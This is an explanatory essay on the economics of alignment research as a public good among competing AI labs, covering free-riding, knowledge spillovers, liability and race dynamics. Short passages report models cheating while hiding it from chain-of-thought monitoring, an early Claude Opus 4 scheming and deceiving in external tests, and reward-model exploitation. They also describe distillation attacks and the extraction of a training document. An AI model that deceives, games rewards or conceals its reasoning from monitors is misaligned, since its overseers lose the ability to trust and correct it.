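# Alignment research as a public good, and free-riding among competing AI labs

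## What alignment research is and what economists mean by a public good

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Much of it happens inside a handful of companies, usually called labs, that train some of the most capable AI models and compete for customers, staff and investors. When one lab publishes a way to make models safer, the others can use it without paying for the work. Economists call such a good a public good. They have long expected private buyers to pay for too little of it, because each buyer can free-ride, that is, benefit from the good while leaving others to pay for it.

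Alignment research mostly produces know-how in the form of safety techniques: training methods, tests, monitoring tools and procedures. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much a person would like a given answer. The developer then trains the original model further so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two competing labs, published the method together in 2017 after trying it on Atari games and simulated robots. Within about six years the leading labs were using it, or close variants, to turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions and decline some harmful requests. Researchers still disagree about how well it will work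 on systems whose output people can no longer judge.

Labs pay for a large part of this research by employing safety teams, though they rarely publish what they spend. Governments pay for some of it through grants and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Philanthropic foundations support independent research groups and academics, and universities contribute salaries and doctoral students.

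### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is nonrival if one party can use it without leaving less for another, and excludable if its owner can withhold it from those who did not pay. Knowledge may cost a great deal to produce the first time, but it is the standard example of a nonrival good. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) illustrates this with the old image of a candle that lights another and burns no less brightly.

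The two properties combine in four ways. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report led from Oxford, illustrate them with goods that matter across borders:

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude others from |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common-pool good: ocean fish stocks |
| **Nonrival** | Club good: an academic journal | Public good: a stable climate |

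AI development involves several of these types of goods. Computing power, research money and skilled people are private goods, since an hour a researcher spends working for one lab is unavailable to the others. A safety technique that three labs share among themselves and keep from everyone else is a club good. If they publish it, the same technique becomes a public good. Knowledge is nonrival whatever its owner does, but its excludability depends partly on whether the owner chooses to share it and partly on how easily it leaks.

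Paul Samuelson founded the modern theory of public goods in 1954 with a paper of only two and a half pages (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). His definition, quoted in *Private Good, Externality, Public Good*, has one criterion, nonrivalry, which means that everyone enjoys the good in common and one person's consumption subtracts nothing from another's. The economist Richard Musgrave was largely responsible for adding a second criterion, exclusion, to the textbooks. James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the strict definition highly restrictive, and few real goods fully meet it. Alignment research does not either, since a lab can keep some results to itself.

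### Samuelson's condition

How much of a public good should there be? Write *G* for the amount, *MB*ᵢ(*G*) for the benefit that party *i* gets from one more unit, and *MC*(*G*) for the cost of that unit. Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount *G*\* is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} MB_i(G^*) = MC(G^*)$$

In words: keep providing the good until everyone's marginal benefits, added together, equal its marginal cost.

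Economists add up everyone's benefits from a public good because the good is nonrival, so one more unit reaches everybody. By contrast, one more loaf of bread feeds one household, so only that household's benefit is weighed against the loaf's cost. In *Public Goods*, Sung explains the difference using demand curves. For a private good, economists add up the quantities people want at each price, and for a public good, they add up the prices people would pay at each quantity.

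Theodore Bergstrom's lecture notes, *Public Goods and Private Goods*, consider two people, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat, and derive the flat size that makes Cecil as well off as possible while holding Dorothy's welfare fixed. At that size, the amount of other goods Cecil would give up for a slightly larger flat, plus the amount Dorothy would give up, equals the cost of the extra space. If together they would give up more than the space costs, they can enlarge the flat, split the bill and both be better off. If they would give up less, they should take a smaller flat.

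A party that pays alone, and cares only about its own benefit, stops earlier, at the amount where

$$MB_i(G) = MC(G)$$

Suppose that five identical labs could each fund alignment projects at $20 million apiece, and that every lab can use every result. The first project is worth $22 million to each lab, and each later project is worth $2 million less than the one before. A lab paying alone funds only two projects, because a third would cost it $20 million and bring it $18 million. The other four labs can use those two results, and they don't fund a third project for the same reason. Yet the third project is worth $90 million to the five labs together. As a group, they should fund projects up to the tenth, which is worth $4 million to each lab, or $20 million in total, and so just covers its cost. These invented figures leave out the public's benefit and the rivalry between the labs, both of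 which affect the size of the real shortfall.

The condition is not easy to meet, even when it is known. Samuelson saw that if people's contributions depend on how much they say they value the good, each has a selfish reason to understate that value. A lab that has to name its share of a joint research budget has the same reason to understate how much it values the research.

### Knowledge, application and the absence of catastrophe

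People who call AI safety a public good may mean the knowledge of how to make a model safe, the work of applying that knowledge, or a world without an AI catastrophe. Free-riding means something different in each case.

Knowledge is nonrival and partly excludable. When Meta trained its models with human feedback, OpenAI could still use the method as before, even if it lost some customers to Meta's models. A lab free-rides on knowledge when it uses a technique without having helped pay for finding it. That use does no harm in itself, because once the technique exists, everyone is safer if every lab has it. The harm comes earlier, when a lab funds less research of its own because it expects others to do it.

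Each lab bears its own costs of applying the knowledge. To use human feedback, a lab has to recruit people to compare answers, pay for computing time and test the result. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add losses that do not appear in a research budget: a smaller head start over competitors, weaker performance (for example, from a speed limit on self-driving cars) and income from products that a company decides not to build. One lab's work to apply the knowledge does not make another lab's model safe. A lab that skips this work free-rides if it still benefits from the public trust and light regulation that other labs' precautions have earned.

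The absence of catastrophe comes closest to a pure public good. Everyone enjoys it, including people who have never used an AI system, and nobody can withhold it from anyone. Nearly all of humanity free-rides on it, in the literal sense of benefiting without contributing, and harms nobody by doing so. A careless lab not only fails to contribute but also endangers what the other labs have paid for, because its own model might cause a catastrophe.

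A lab can be a free-rider in one sense but not the other. A lab that copies every published technique and funds no research free-rides on knowledge, yet it contributes to everyone's safety by applying those techniques. Another lab might publish a great deal of alignment research but then put safety at risk by releasing a model in haste. Someone who judged the two labs' contributions to safety by their research budgets alone would rank them in the wrong order.

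### How the idea developed

The economic argument began with research in general. In 1959 Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked whether private firms would pay for enough basic research. According to *Apresentação* (Albuquerque 2008), an introduction to a reprint of Nelson's paper, he argued that they would not, because the results are hard to predict and often prove useful to someone other than the firm that paid. A firm that considers only its own expected revenue will therefore invest too little. Nelson thought universities were the best place for such work, because they have reasons to publish quickly, and he also suggested that firms could share the effort.

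In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons to expect too little research: it is risky, the inventor can capture only part of its value, and a result costs the same to produce however many people use it. Arrow also argued that no price for information can lead to both enough production and enough use. If information is free, everyone who can benefit will use it, but nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. If its owner charges for it or keeps it secret, the owner earns a return, but too few people use it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have it, and then they have no need to pay. Arrow concluded that efficient research requires funding from government or another body not run for profit.

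By 1998, this argument was common in policy writing. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explained that some discoveries spill over to firms that free-ride on them, which raises the return to society but not to the investor. Nelson grew more doubtful of this framing, though not of the conclusion. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that treating universities merely as a fix for market failure misrepresents them, since scientific communities have their own aims and traditions. The objection applies to alignment research too. Many of the people who do it, both inside and outside the labs, care about the result for its own sake, so a model that assumes people seek only profit will underestimate how much of it they do.

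AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, later applied the idea to advanced AI, using a classification from Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation. Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the supply. Asteroid defence is a "single best effort" good, because one capable country can provide it for all. Disease eradication is a "weakest link" good, because it fails if a single country fails. Nuclear non-proliferation depends on mutual restraint. AI Impacts grouped the technical problems of AI safety with asteroid defence and expected some government to make a serious attempt at them, as long as no race was under way. It considered it harder to keep any country from capturing the benefits of a superhuman AI for itself, and classed that problem as one of mutual restraint.

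Barrett's categories also apply to companies, although the post assumed that governments would lead AI development, which has not happened. Knowledge of a safety technique is close to a best-effort good, since all labs can use what one discovers. The absence of catastrophe looks more like a weakest-link good if any single lab's model could cause one. An additional lab could then make a discovery more likely but reduce the chance that every lab applies it.

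Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, applied the argument to competing companies. They focus more on whether companies apply safety knowledge than on the knowledge itself. A company that cuts its safety work to move faster gains ground on its competitors, who then have a reason to cut theirs. All of them may end up with riskier systems and much the same positions in the race, which each likes less than if all had kept up their precautions. The argument depends on a real advantage to being first, and they concede that there may be none. Companies that enter a market late can often free-ride on the leader's research, and where that is profitable, there is less to gain from rushing.

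In the Oxford-led report of March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues list seven candidates for what the public good is: technical safety, scientific understanding of AI, the capacity to govern it, infrastructure for developing it, human agency, a shared stock of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity. They do not choose among them, but they separate the core good, such as safe and controllable AI, from the tools that help provide it, and note that the tools may be rival or excludable even when the core good is neither. They also warn that some safety measures make AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example. It made models easier to control and also much easier to sell, so a lab that publishes an improvement to it may be helping its competitors make their products better as well as safer.

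## Which safety research results a lab can keep to itself

Whether competitors benefit from a lab's safety research depends partly on the form a result takes. Someone can pass on a one-sentence finding in conversation, but a filter tuned to one company's product may be of little use to anyone else. When other labs can use research without paying for it, economists call this a knowledge spillover.

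### From ideas to know-how

General ideas and negative findings are the hardest outputs to withhold. In March 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment in which it penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A competitor can act on that result without any code or data, by leaving such penalties out of its own training. But a lab can still hide a negative finding, because a failed experiment leaves no trace in a product. If nobody at the lab mentions it, other labs may waste money repeating it.

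A lab can keep a paper to itself only until publication. When Google DeepMind published more than 100 pages on its approach to AI safety in April 2025, every competitor could read them the same day, though putting a paper to use takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations in the US economy, found that science took an average of 3.3 years to pass between firms, while technology took 4.8 years between the same firms. The lag is probably much shorter in AI today because researchers post papers online before journals review them, but published science may well still spread faster than unpublished technology.

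Code and test suites are harder to pass on in conversation than ideas, but much easier to use once a lab releases them. Anthropic first built automated auditing agents for its own use and ran them on its Claude 4 models, which came out in May 2025. It then gave the UK's AI Security Institute an early copy, and in October 2025 released the tool to everyone as Petri. In Petri, one AI model simulates situations in which the model under test might deceive someone or help with a harmful request, and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. The company has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other labs will trust its results.

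Even an open tool may depend on things that aren't public. Models can often recognise an artificial test, so the third version of Petri has an add-on that makes tests more realistic. Anthropic says the add-on can run a test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Outside researchers may not have access to either, though the model's developer does.

Training data stays private more easily. A lab can publish a method without the examples it trained on, and competitors rarely see the originals. But they can make a substitute by querying the finished model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese lab DeepSeek of doing this with Claude. Among other things, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which gave it scores for training its own models without having to build a grader.

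Parts of a training recipe can leak while the full recipe stays private. The full recipe includes the data, the order of the training stages, the settings for each stage and the checks along the way. In late 2025, Richard Weiss, a user, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document of about 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words) describing the character that Anthropic wanted the model to have. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss repeated the request ten times and got almost identical answers, which made it unlikely that the model had invented the text. Anthropic's Amanda Askell then confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document of this kind. A competitor could copy the text but would still have to work out how Anthropic had used it in training.

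A classifier tuned to one product is harder still for others to use. In early 2025 Anthropic published the method behind its "constitutional classifiers", which screen messages to and from Claude to block, for example, help with chemical weapons, but it did not release the classifiers themselves. Another lab can build its own from the paper, and would probably have to anyway, since its products have different users and rules.

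Nobody outside a lab can repeat an experiment on a model the lab has not released. Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, an independent testing group, which advised against releasing that version because of how often it schemed and deceived. The public knows this only because Anthropic included Apollo's findings in its May 2025 report on the finished model.

Much of what a lab's staff know is unwritten, so the lab keeps it from outsiders without trying. But the lab cannot easily keep it from a researcher's next employer.

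### How labs exclude others, and how exclusion fails

Most companies that want to protect an invention rely on secrecy or on being first to market. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked managers at 1,478 research labs in US manufacturing in 1994 what share of their innovations each form of protection had worked for. For new products, secrecy and being first to market each worked for just over half. For new production processes, secrecy did best, because outsiders seldom see how a firm makes things. Patents came last among the main forms of protection for both products and processes.

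Customers see a model's answers but not its training, so a safety technique usually resembles a production process, and secrecy should protect it fairly well. But an AI model may itself contain the secret, as Anthropic found with the document that Weiss recovered. Askell said the company already intended to publish it, and Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic released a longer version in January 2026, under terms that let anyone use it freely. Anthropic lost some control over the timing because of the leak, but it is hard to tell whether it lost anything else.

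A lab that wants only a head start can delay publication instead. According to press reports in 2025, Google DeepMind holds back some papers on generative AI for six months. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data on 100 American firms in other industries. Their rivals generally learned how a new product or process worked within about a year, and learned of a decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months. If AI research leaks at a similar rate, a lab can often keep a result secret for six months but usually not for two years. Mansfield's lags are shorter than those in the citation study, perhaps because a firm can know about a technique long before it builds on it.

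Contracts bind only the people who sign them. Labs can require staff to keep secrets, but courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, do not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. English courts enforce some, which matters for Google DeepMind in London. Labs also set terms for their customers. Anthropic's forbid the copying that it accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

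Unlike secrecy, a patent can stop a competitor that makes the same discovery independently, but the inventor has to disclose the method. In Cohen and colleagues' survey, managers' most common reason for not applying for a patent was the ease of legally inventing around it, and many also worried about how much an application would reveal. A lab that patented a training method would also struggle to detect infringement, because it cannot see inside competitors' training runs.

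Some leading labs apply for few patents. In 2025, OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications, Anthropic seven and xAI none, compared with 671 AI filings from Google, according to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). PatentVest, which sells patent research, concludes in *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) that OpenAI patents products and not alignment methods. OpenAI also pledges in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use its patents only defensively, as long as others do not act against it. Anthropic has helped found a group whose members share patents on AI models, according to the patent news site ip fray. Patents therefore seem unlikely to stop one of these labs from using another's safety technique.

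Restricting access to the model works well before release, when only staff and chosen testers can use it. After release, a company has to keep out a few competitors while serving millions of customers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it found resellers offering it there through large networks of accounts, including one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

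The cost of computing can keep people from using even a published method. A university group may understand a training technique but be unable to afford a model large enough to try it on. Cost is less of a barrier for leading labs, which can all pay for large training runs. It therefore tends to exclude independent researchers who might have improved the technique, but not the lab's direct competitors. Copying a finished model is also far cheaper than developing one, although copying on a large scale still takes advanced chips.

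### Leaks through people and products

Researchers take their experience with them when they change jobs. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a research team and led work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led alignment work there, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines, a new lab, about six months later. Each new lab gives researchers another place to go, so labs probably can't keep secrets as long in an industry with many labs as in one with few.

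Informal talk between labs leaves no record, so nobody knows how much information spreads this way. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, and their researchers have former colleagues in common and meet at conferences. A general idea can spread very quickly through conversation, but a training recipe is much too long to pass on that way. Informal talk also probably reaches labs in San Francisco sooner than labs in Beijing.

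Competitors can also learn from how a product behaves. The copying that Anthropic describes is a form of distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in the three campaigns, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is Anthropic's own account, published while it was arguing for limits on chip exports to China. Still, the US labs take the problem seriously enough to work together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect such copying, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

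Distillation seems to spread capability more readily than safety. Anthropic expects, with good reason, that models made this way will lack most of Claude's safeguards. The three labs mainly collected answers about coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which would contain few refusals to learn from. A classifier that runs alongside Claude is not part of its answers, so training on them would not copy it. Rivals could therefore erase much of a lab's commercial lead by training on its model's answers, without gaining its safety techniques.

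### What papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain from practice and that a paper does not convey. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed several British laboratories as they tried to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful teams had all been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser, and help from someone who only knew about the design was not enough. Even people willing to share everything could not write down all the details that mattered, partly because they did not know which ones did.

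Reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves similar room for judgement. Someone has to write instructions for the people who compare answers, decide what to do when they disagree, and notice when a model starts to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. A researcher who has seen this exploitation several times will probably spot it sooner than one who has only read about it. So hiring one experienced person can be worth more to a lab than reading many papers, and a lab that publishes a technique in full may still remain the best at using it for some time.

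Tacit knowledge, unlike the published method, is at least partly rival. When staff move, their knowledge spreads, but their old employer loses some of its ability to use it. Vallone's advice to Anthropic doesn't reduce what her former colleagues at OpenAI know, but OpenAI no longer has her time.

### Research that makes models safer and more capable

When a safety technique also makes models more capable or easier to sell, a lab has a commercial reason to pay for the research and keep the result secret.

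Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how large the commercial benefit of safety research can be. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but lacked this training. A safety researcher could take this as evidence that the method brings a model closer to what people want, and a sales team could use it to argue that a small, cheap model could beat a large, expensive one.

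Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems when people can't judge their work unaided. In one approach, a second model looks for mistakes in an answer, and a person uses its criticisms to decide how good the answer is. This may help people catch errors or deception they would otherwise miss. But labs also improve their models by rewarding good answers, so a method one lab develops as a safety check can help another lab score answers to harder questions and train on them. The grading that DeepSeek allegedly obtained from Claude was useful for this reason.

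Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that safety spending is generally hard to separate from spending on product quality. Models still generate falsehoods presented as fact, for instance, and a company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, so companies have a strong incentive to work on it. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks this incentive does not extend to preventing rare catastrophes, because customers do not reliably reward a company for making them less likely. On this view, labs have good reason to fund research on everyday reliability and keep the results secret. Research aimed only at catastrophes has less commercial value, so labs have less reason to fund it or to hide what they find.

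People disagree about whether alignment research can be separated from capability research. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that governments publish alignment methods and keep capability research secret. It argues that publishing these methods would make everyone safer and that a country would lose almost no strategic advantage by doing so, because the methods only prevent loss of control and do not help anyone train bigger models. It also claims that they do not help to build better products, which is hard to reconcile with the history of human feedback.

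It concedes elsewhere that human feedback improves both safety and capability, and describes a spectrum between the two. Tests, monitoring systems and interpretability tools (which examine what happens inside a model) lie near the safety end. For methods in the middle, it suggests removing the details that would help with capability, and accepting a small downside where that is impossible. But the details another lab would need to reproduce a training method may also give the method its commercial value. Readers of an edited paper might then learn that a technique works without learning enough to use it.

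The distinction between safety and capability research seems to hold better for tools that examine a finished model than for methods that train one. Anthropic could release Petri without revealing how to build Claude. But a competitor that uses Petri to find a flaw in its own model can fix the flaw and sell a better product, so the two kinds of research still overlap. Labs that promise to publish their safety research while protecting their capability research will have to decide case by case what to publish, and they have a financial interest in those decisions.

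### The outputs compared

The durations in this table are rough judgements, and a single leak or resignation could shorten most of them.

| Output | How excludable | How long exclusion lasts | Who can use it once it is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea or negative finding | Hardly at all once people talk about it | Perhaps months; indefinitely if nobody mentions a failed experiment | Any lab, at almost no cost |
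| Paper | Fully before publication, not at all afterwards | As long as the lab delays, unless the main idea leaks first | Anyone with the skills to apply it |
| Code and test suites | Fully until release | About five months for Anthropic's auditing agents, from the release of Claude 4 to that of Petri | Anyone with access to a model to test |
| Training data | Mostly, but competitors can make a substitute by questioning the product | Until a competitor has collected enough answers from the released model | Labs that train their own models |
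| Full training recipe | Mostly, though parts of it escape | Perhaps a year, if Mansfield's figures hold for AI | Labs with comparable models and computing power |
| Classifier tuned to one product | Almost fully, even when the method is public | As long as the lab keeps its files secure | Few others, unless they retrain it |
| Findings on an unreleased model | Almost fully | Until the lab discloses them or releases that model | Anyone can act on them, but only people with access can check them |
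| Staff know-how | Fully from readers, poorly from a new employer | Until someone who has it leaves | The lab that hires that person |

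## Two separate reasons why labs spend too little on alignment

A lab that kept its alignment results completely secret would still spend too little on alignment. Competitors could not use the results for free, but most of the people the results protect would still pay the lab nothing.

Labs have two separate reasons to underspend on alignment: the knowledge spillover to their competitors, and the catastrophe externality, which is the harm that a lab's failure does to others. Either can exist without the other. A lab with no competitors would have nobody to copy its research, but it could still endanger the public. If labs' failures hurt only themselves, each would still hope that another paid for the research.

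### The precedent of clean technology

Environmental economists draw the same distinction. In *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) start with a polluting factory. Its owner has to pay for steel and labour, so buys only what the factory needs, but has no such reason to limit the smoke. A firm that invents a cleaner process has the opposite problem, because it bears the whole cost while competitors imitate the invention and customers often pay less for it than it is worth to them. Markets therefore produce too much pollution and too little invention. They neglect technology that reduces pollution for both reasons, so Jaffe and colleagues call it "doubly underprovided".

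The two failures also make each other worse. While pollution is free, few firms want a cleaner process, so its inventor would earn little even with a perfect patent. A tax on emissions creates demand for the process, which gives the inventor a stronger incentive even though competitors will still take part of the return. Similarly, a lab that would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe has little reason to adopt a technique that prevents one, even if the technique is free.

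Competition can produce too much research when much of what a firm gains from an invention comes out of its competitors' profits. Evidence from other industries suggests that spillovers usually outweigh this effect. AI labs may overspend on capability research that wins customers from each other while underspending on research that mainly protects the public.

Clean technology is an imperfect analogy for AI. A government can measure emissions and tax them by the tonne, but nobody can yet measure a lab's chance of causing a catastrophe. Labs also have a reason to make each other safer that polluters mostly lack, because a catastrophe at one lab could ruin all the others, while a power company loses little from a competitor's pollution.

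### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A safety technique costs $10 million to develop and nothing more to adopt. There are four labs. Each lab that uses the technique cuts its own chance of causing a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 and gains $2 million from better products. A catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion. Each lab would lose $500 billion of that, or $2 trillion for all four, and outsiders would lose the other $8 trillion.

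When a single lab adopts the technique, the chance of a catastrophe falls by 1 in 100,000. Each lab would lose $500 billion in the catastrophe, so this reduction is worth $5 million to each of them. Outsiders would lose $8 trillion, so it is worth $80 million to them. In total, the world gets $100 million in lower risk, plus the $2 million in better products.

Now suppose one lab considers paying for the technique and keeping it secret. It would gain $2 million from better products and $5 million from lower risk. The total of $7 million is less than the $10 million cost, so the lab does not fund it.

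If all four labs use the technique, the risk falls four times as far:

| Who benefits | Better products | Lower risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab that pays | $2m | 4 × $5m = $20m | $22m |
| The other three labs | 3 × $2m = $6m | 3 × $20m = $60m | $66m |
| All four labs together | $8m | $80m | $88m |
| Outsiders | none | 4 × $80m = $320m | $320m |
| The world | $8m | $400m | $408m |

The technique is now worth $22 million to the lab that pays for it, so funding it makes sense, though each lab would prefer that another lab pay. Everyone else gains $386 million, of which $66 million goes to the other labs and $320 million to outsiders.

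A lab can therefore benefit from giving a technique away when a catastrophe caused by a competitor would ruin that lab too. Of the funding lab's $22 million benefit, $15 million comes from competitors using the technique, which makes them less likely to cause such a catastrophe. Once the lab has developed the technique, it should keep it secret only if sharing it would reduce the value of the lab's lead by more than $15 million.

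The $66 million that goes to the other labs has two sources. Like the funder, each of the three labs gains $7 million from using the technique on its own models, and this $21 million is the knowledge spillover in the strict sense. The remaining $45 million comes from being less exposed to one another's failures and to the funder's. On these figures, the catastrophe externality accounts for $365 million of the gap, far more than the spillover.

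A lab would have more reason to fund a technique with more commercial value. If the technique raised the value of each lab's products by $200 million, as a new version of human feedback might, any lab would fund it alone, and most of the other labs' gains would be a spillover.

### What each remedy leaves undone

A subsidy or a shared research budget addresses the knowledge spillover, and liability or regulation addresses the catastrophe externality. To see how much each remedy helps, suppose the technique in the example brings the same benefits but costs more to develop.

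If the four labs pool their money to develop a technique they can all use, they will pay up to $88 million, its combined value to them. They no longer free-ride on each other's research. But they would still turn down the technique if it cost $200 million, even though it is worth $408 million to the world, because they don't count its value to outsiders.

Suppose instead that each lab must compensate everyone else for any catastrophe it causes, and that it can always pay. Using the technique is now worth $102 million to a lab, because the lab would bear the full $10 trillion cost of a catastrophe it caused. One lab would fund a $10 million technique for its own use, but not a $150 million one, even though the other three labs would each gain $102 million from using it. Liability raises the knowledge spillover, which is the other three labs' benefit from using the technique on their own models,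 from $21 million to $306 million. It also removes the funder's safety reason for sharing, because the other labs would have to compensate it for any catastrophe they caused. Labs would pay up to $408 million for the technique only if they pooled their money and also faced full liability.

A government could pay part of the cost. In the original example, a lab given a grant of slightly more than $3 million would develop the technique for its own use, which would benefit the world by $102 million. If the grant required publication and the other three labs adopted the technique, the benefit would rise to $408 million. Jaffe and colleagues favour subsidies where firms can expect some return, since firms often know better than officials which ideas are practical. They see a case for public laboratories or research contracts where the firm would get hardly any of the benefit. They also warn that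 when trained scientists are scarce, some of the extra money just raises their pay. This probably applies to alignment, where few people have much experience, so a government may need to fund training as well.

Paying for knowledge does not ensure that anyone applies it. The US Department of Energy gave small and medium-sized companies free advice on saving energy from teams of university engineers. The companies adopted only about half of the recommended projects, even though the projects looked profitable for them. A lab has even less reason to adopt a safety technique that slows its products down and mostly protects other people.

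Environmental economists therefore tend to recommend a price on emissions together with support for research. An article on the news site Grist cites several studies that found the combination costs less than either policy alone. But governments often subsidise research while putting off the tax, partly because recipients welcome a subsidy and its cost is spread across many people. Jaffe and colleagues accept subsidies without the tax as a second-best policy that can still do more good than harm.

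AI policy is in a similar position. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. Requiring labs by law to apply a safety technique would directly address part of the catastrophe externality and give labs a reason to look for cheaper ways to comply, but it would not determine which lab pays for that search.

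### Why liability stops at a lab's assets

A court can take only what a lab has. If the $500 billion that each lab loses in the example is everything it owns, a court could order the lab that caused the catastrophe to pay the other $9.5 trillion but would collect nothing. The technique would then still be worth only $7 million to a lab that used it alone, as if there were no liability. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof.

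For a lab with assets *A* that causes harm *D*, the most it can lose is the smaller of the two:

$$\text{loss to the lab} = \min(A, D)$$

Once the harm from a disaster exceeds a lab's assets, any further harm costs the lab nothing, so liability is weakest for the worst disasters. If a lab worth $500 billion took a precaution that reduced the damage from a catastrophe from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, the world would save $9 trillion, but the lab would save nothing because it would be bankrupt either way.

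Trout reports strong evidence from environmental law that firms take less care when they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. In theory, a firm that expects to go bankrupt may instead spend freely on precautions, since its creditors would otherwise get the money. But this effect matters little when an accident is very unlikely.

Trout tests whether AI companies are judgment-proof by considering a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could have paid, but many startups probably could not. OpenAI was hard to classify. Investors valued it at $300 billion, but it was losing billions of dollars a year, and its assets were mostly software, reputation and the skills of staff who were free to leave. Trout concludes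 that limited assets are not the industry's main problem.

That conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, which reflects what insurers can pay, not how much harm AI could do. In 2025, even the largest of these companies had market values only in the low trillions of dollars, so a $10 trillion catastrophe would have cost more than any of them was worth. A company's valuation would also probably collapse on the day it caused such a catastrophe. Governments may weaken liability further by rescuing companies they consider too important to lose, and they cannot convincingly promise not to.

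No lab could pay $9.5 trillion in damages after a catastrophe, but a government could charge labs for the risk in advance. If each lab paid a fee equal to the harm it could be expected to cause others, adopting the technique in the example would reduce its fee by $95 million, and a lab can pay sums of that size. Compulsory insurance works in a similar way, up to the limit of what insurers will cover. But both require someone to estimate the risk, and nobody can tell whether a technique has cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. A regulator that instead requires labs to use certain techniques needs less precise knowledge, but it has to know which techniques work, and the labs usually know more about that than the regulator does.

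### How much of the danger comes from the race?

Labs can endanger others by moving too fast as well as by neglecting alignment research. Gan (2026) asks in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* how much of their speed comes from competition for commercial leadership and how much from each lab counting only its own share of the danger.

The model follows three labs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, always uses 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also means spending longer with each dangerous system. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps some value, and one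 wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by 2.5.

Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the danger, added up over the whole period. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab, to maximise their joint profit, would accept another month of delay whenever *V* is at least *r*, the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. A lab that chooses for itself accepts the delay only if

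$$V \ge r + (N-1)r + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The second term appears because a lab that counts only one *N*th of the danger demands *N* times the reduction before it will wait. The third is what it gives up in its chance of the prize. With Gan's figures the three terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5% a month, so the racing lab's threshold is about 33 times as high as the common rule's.

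The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each lab still counted only its share of the danger, they would take 55 months and the probability would be 12%.

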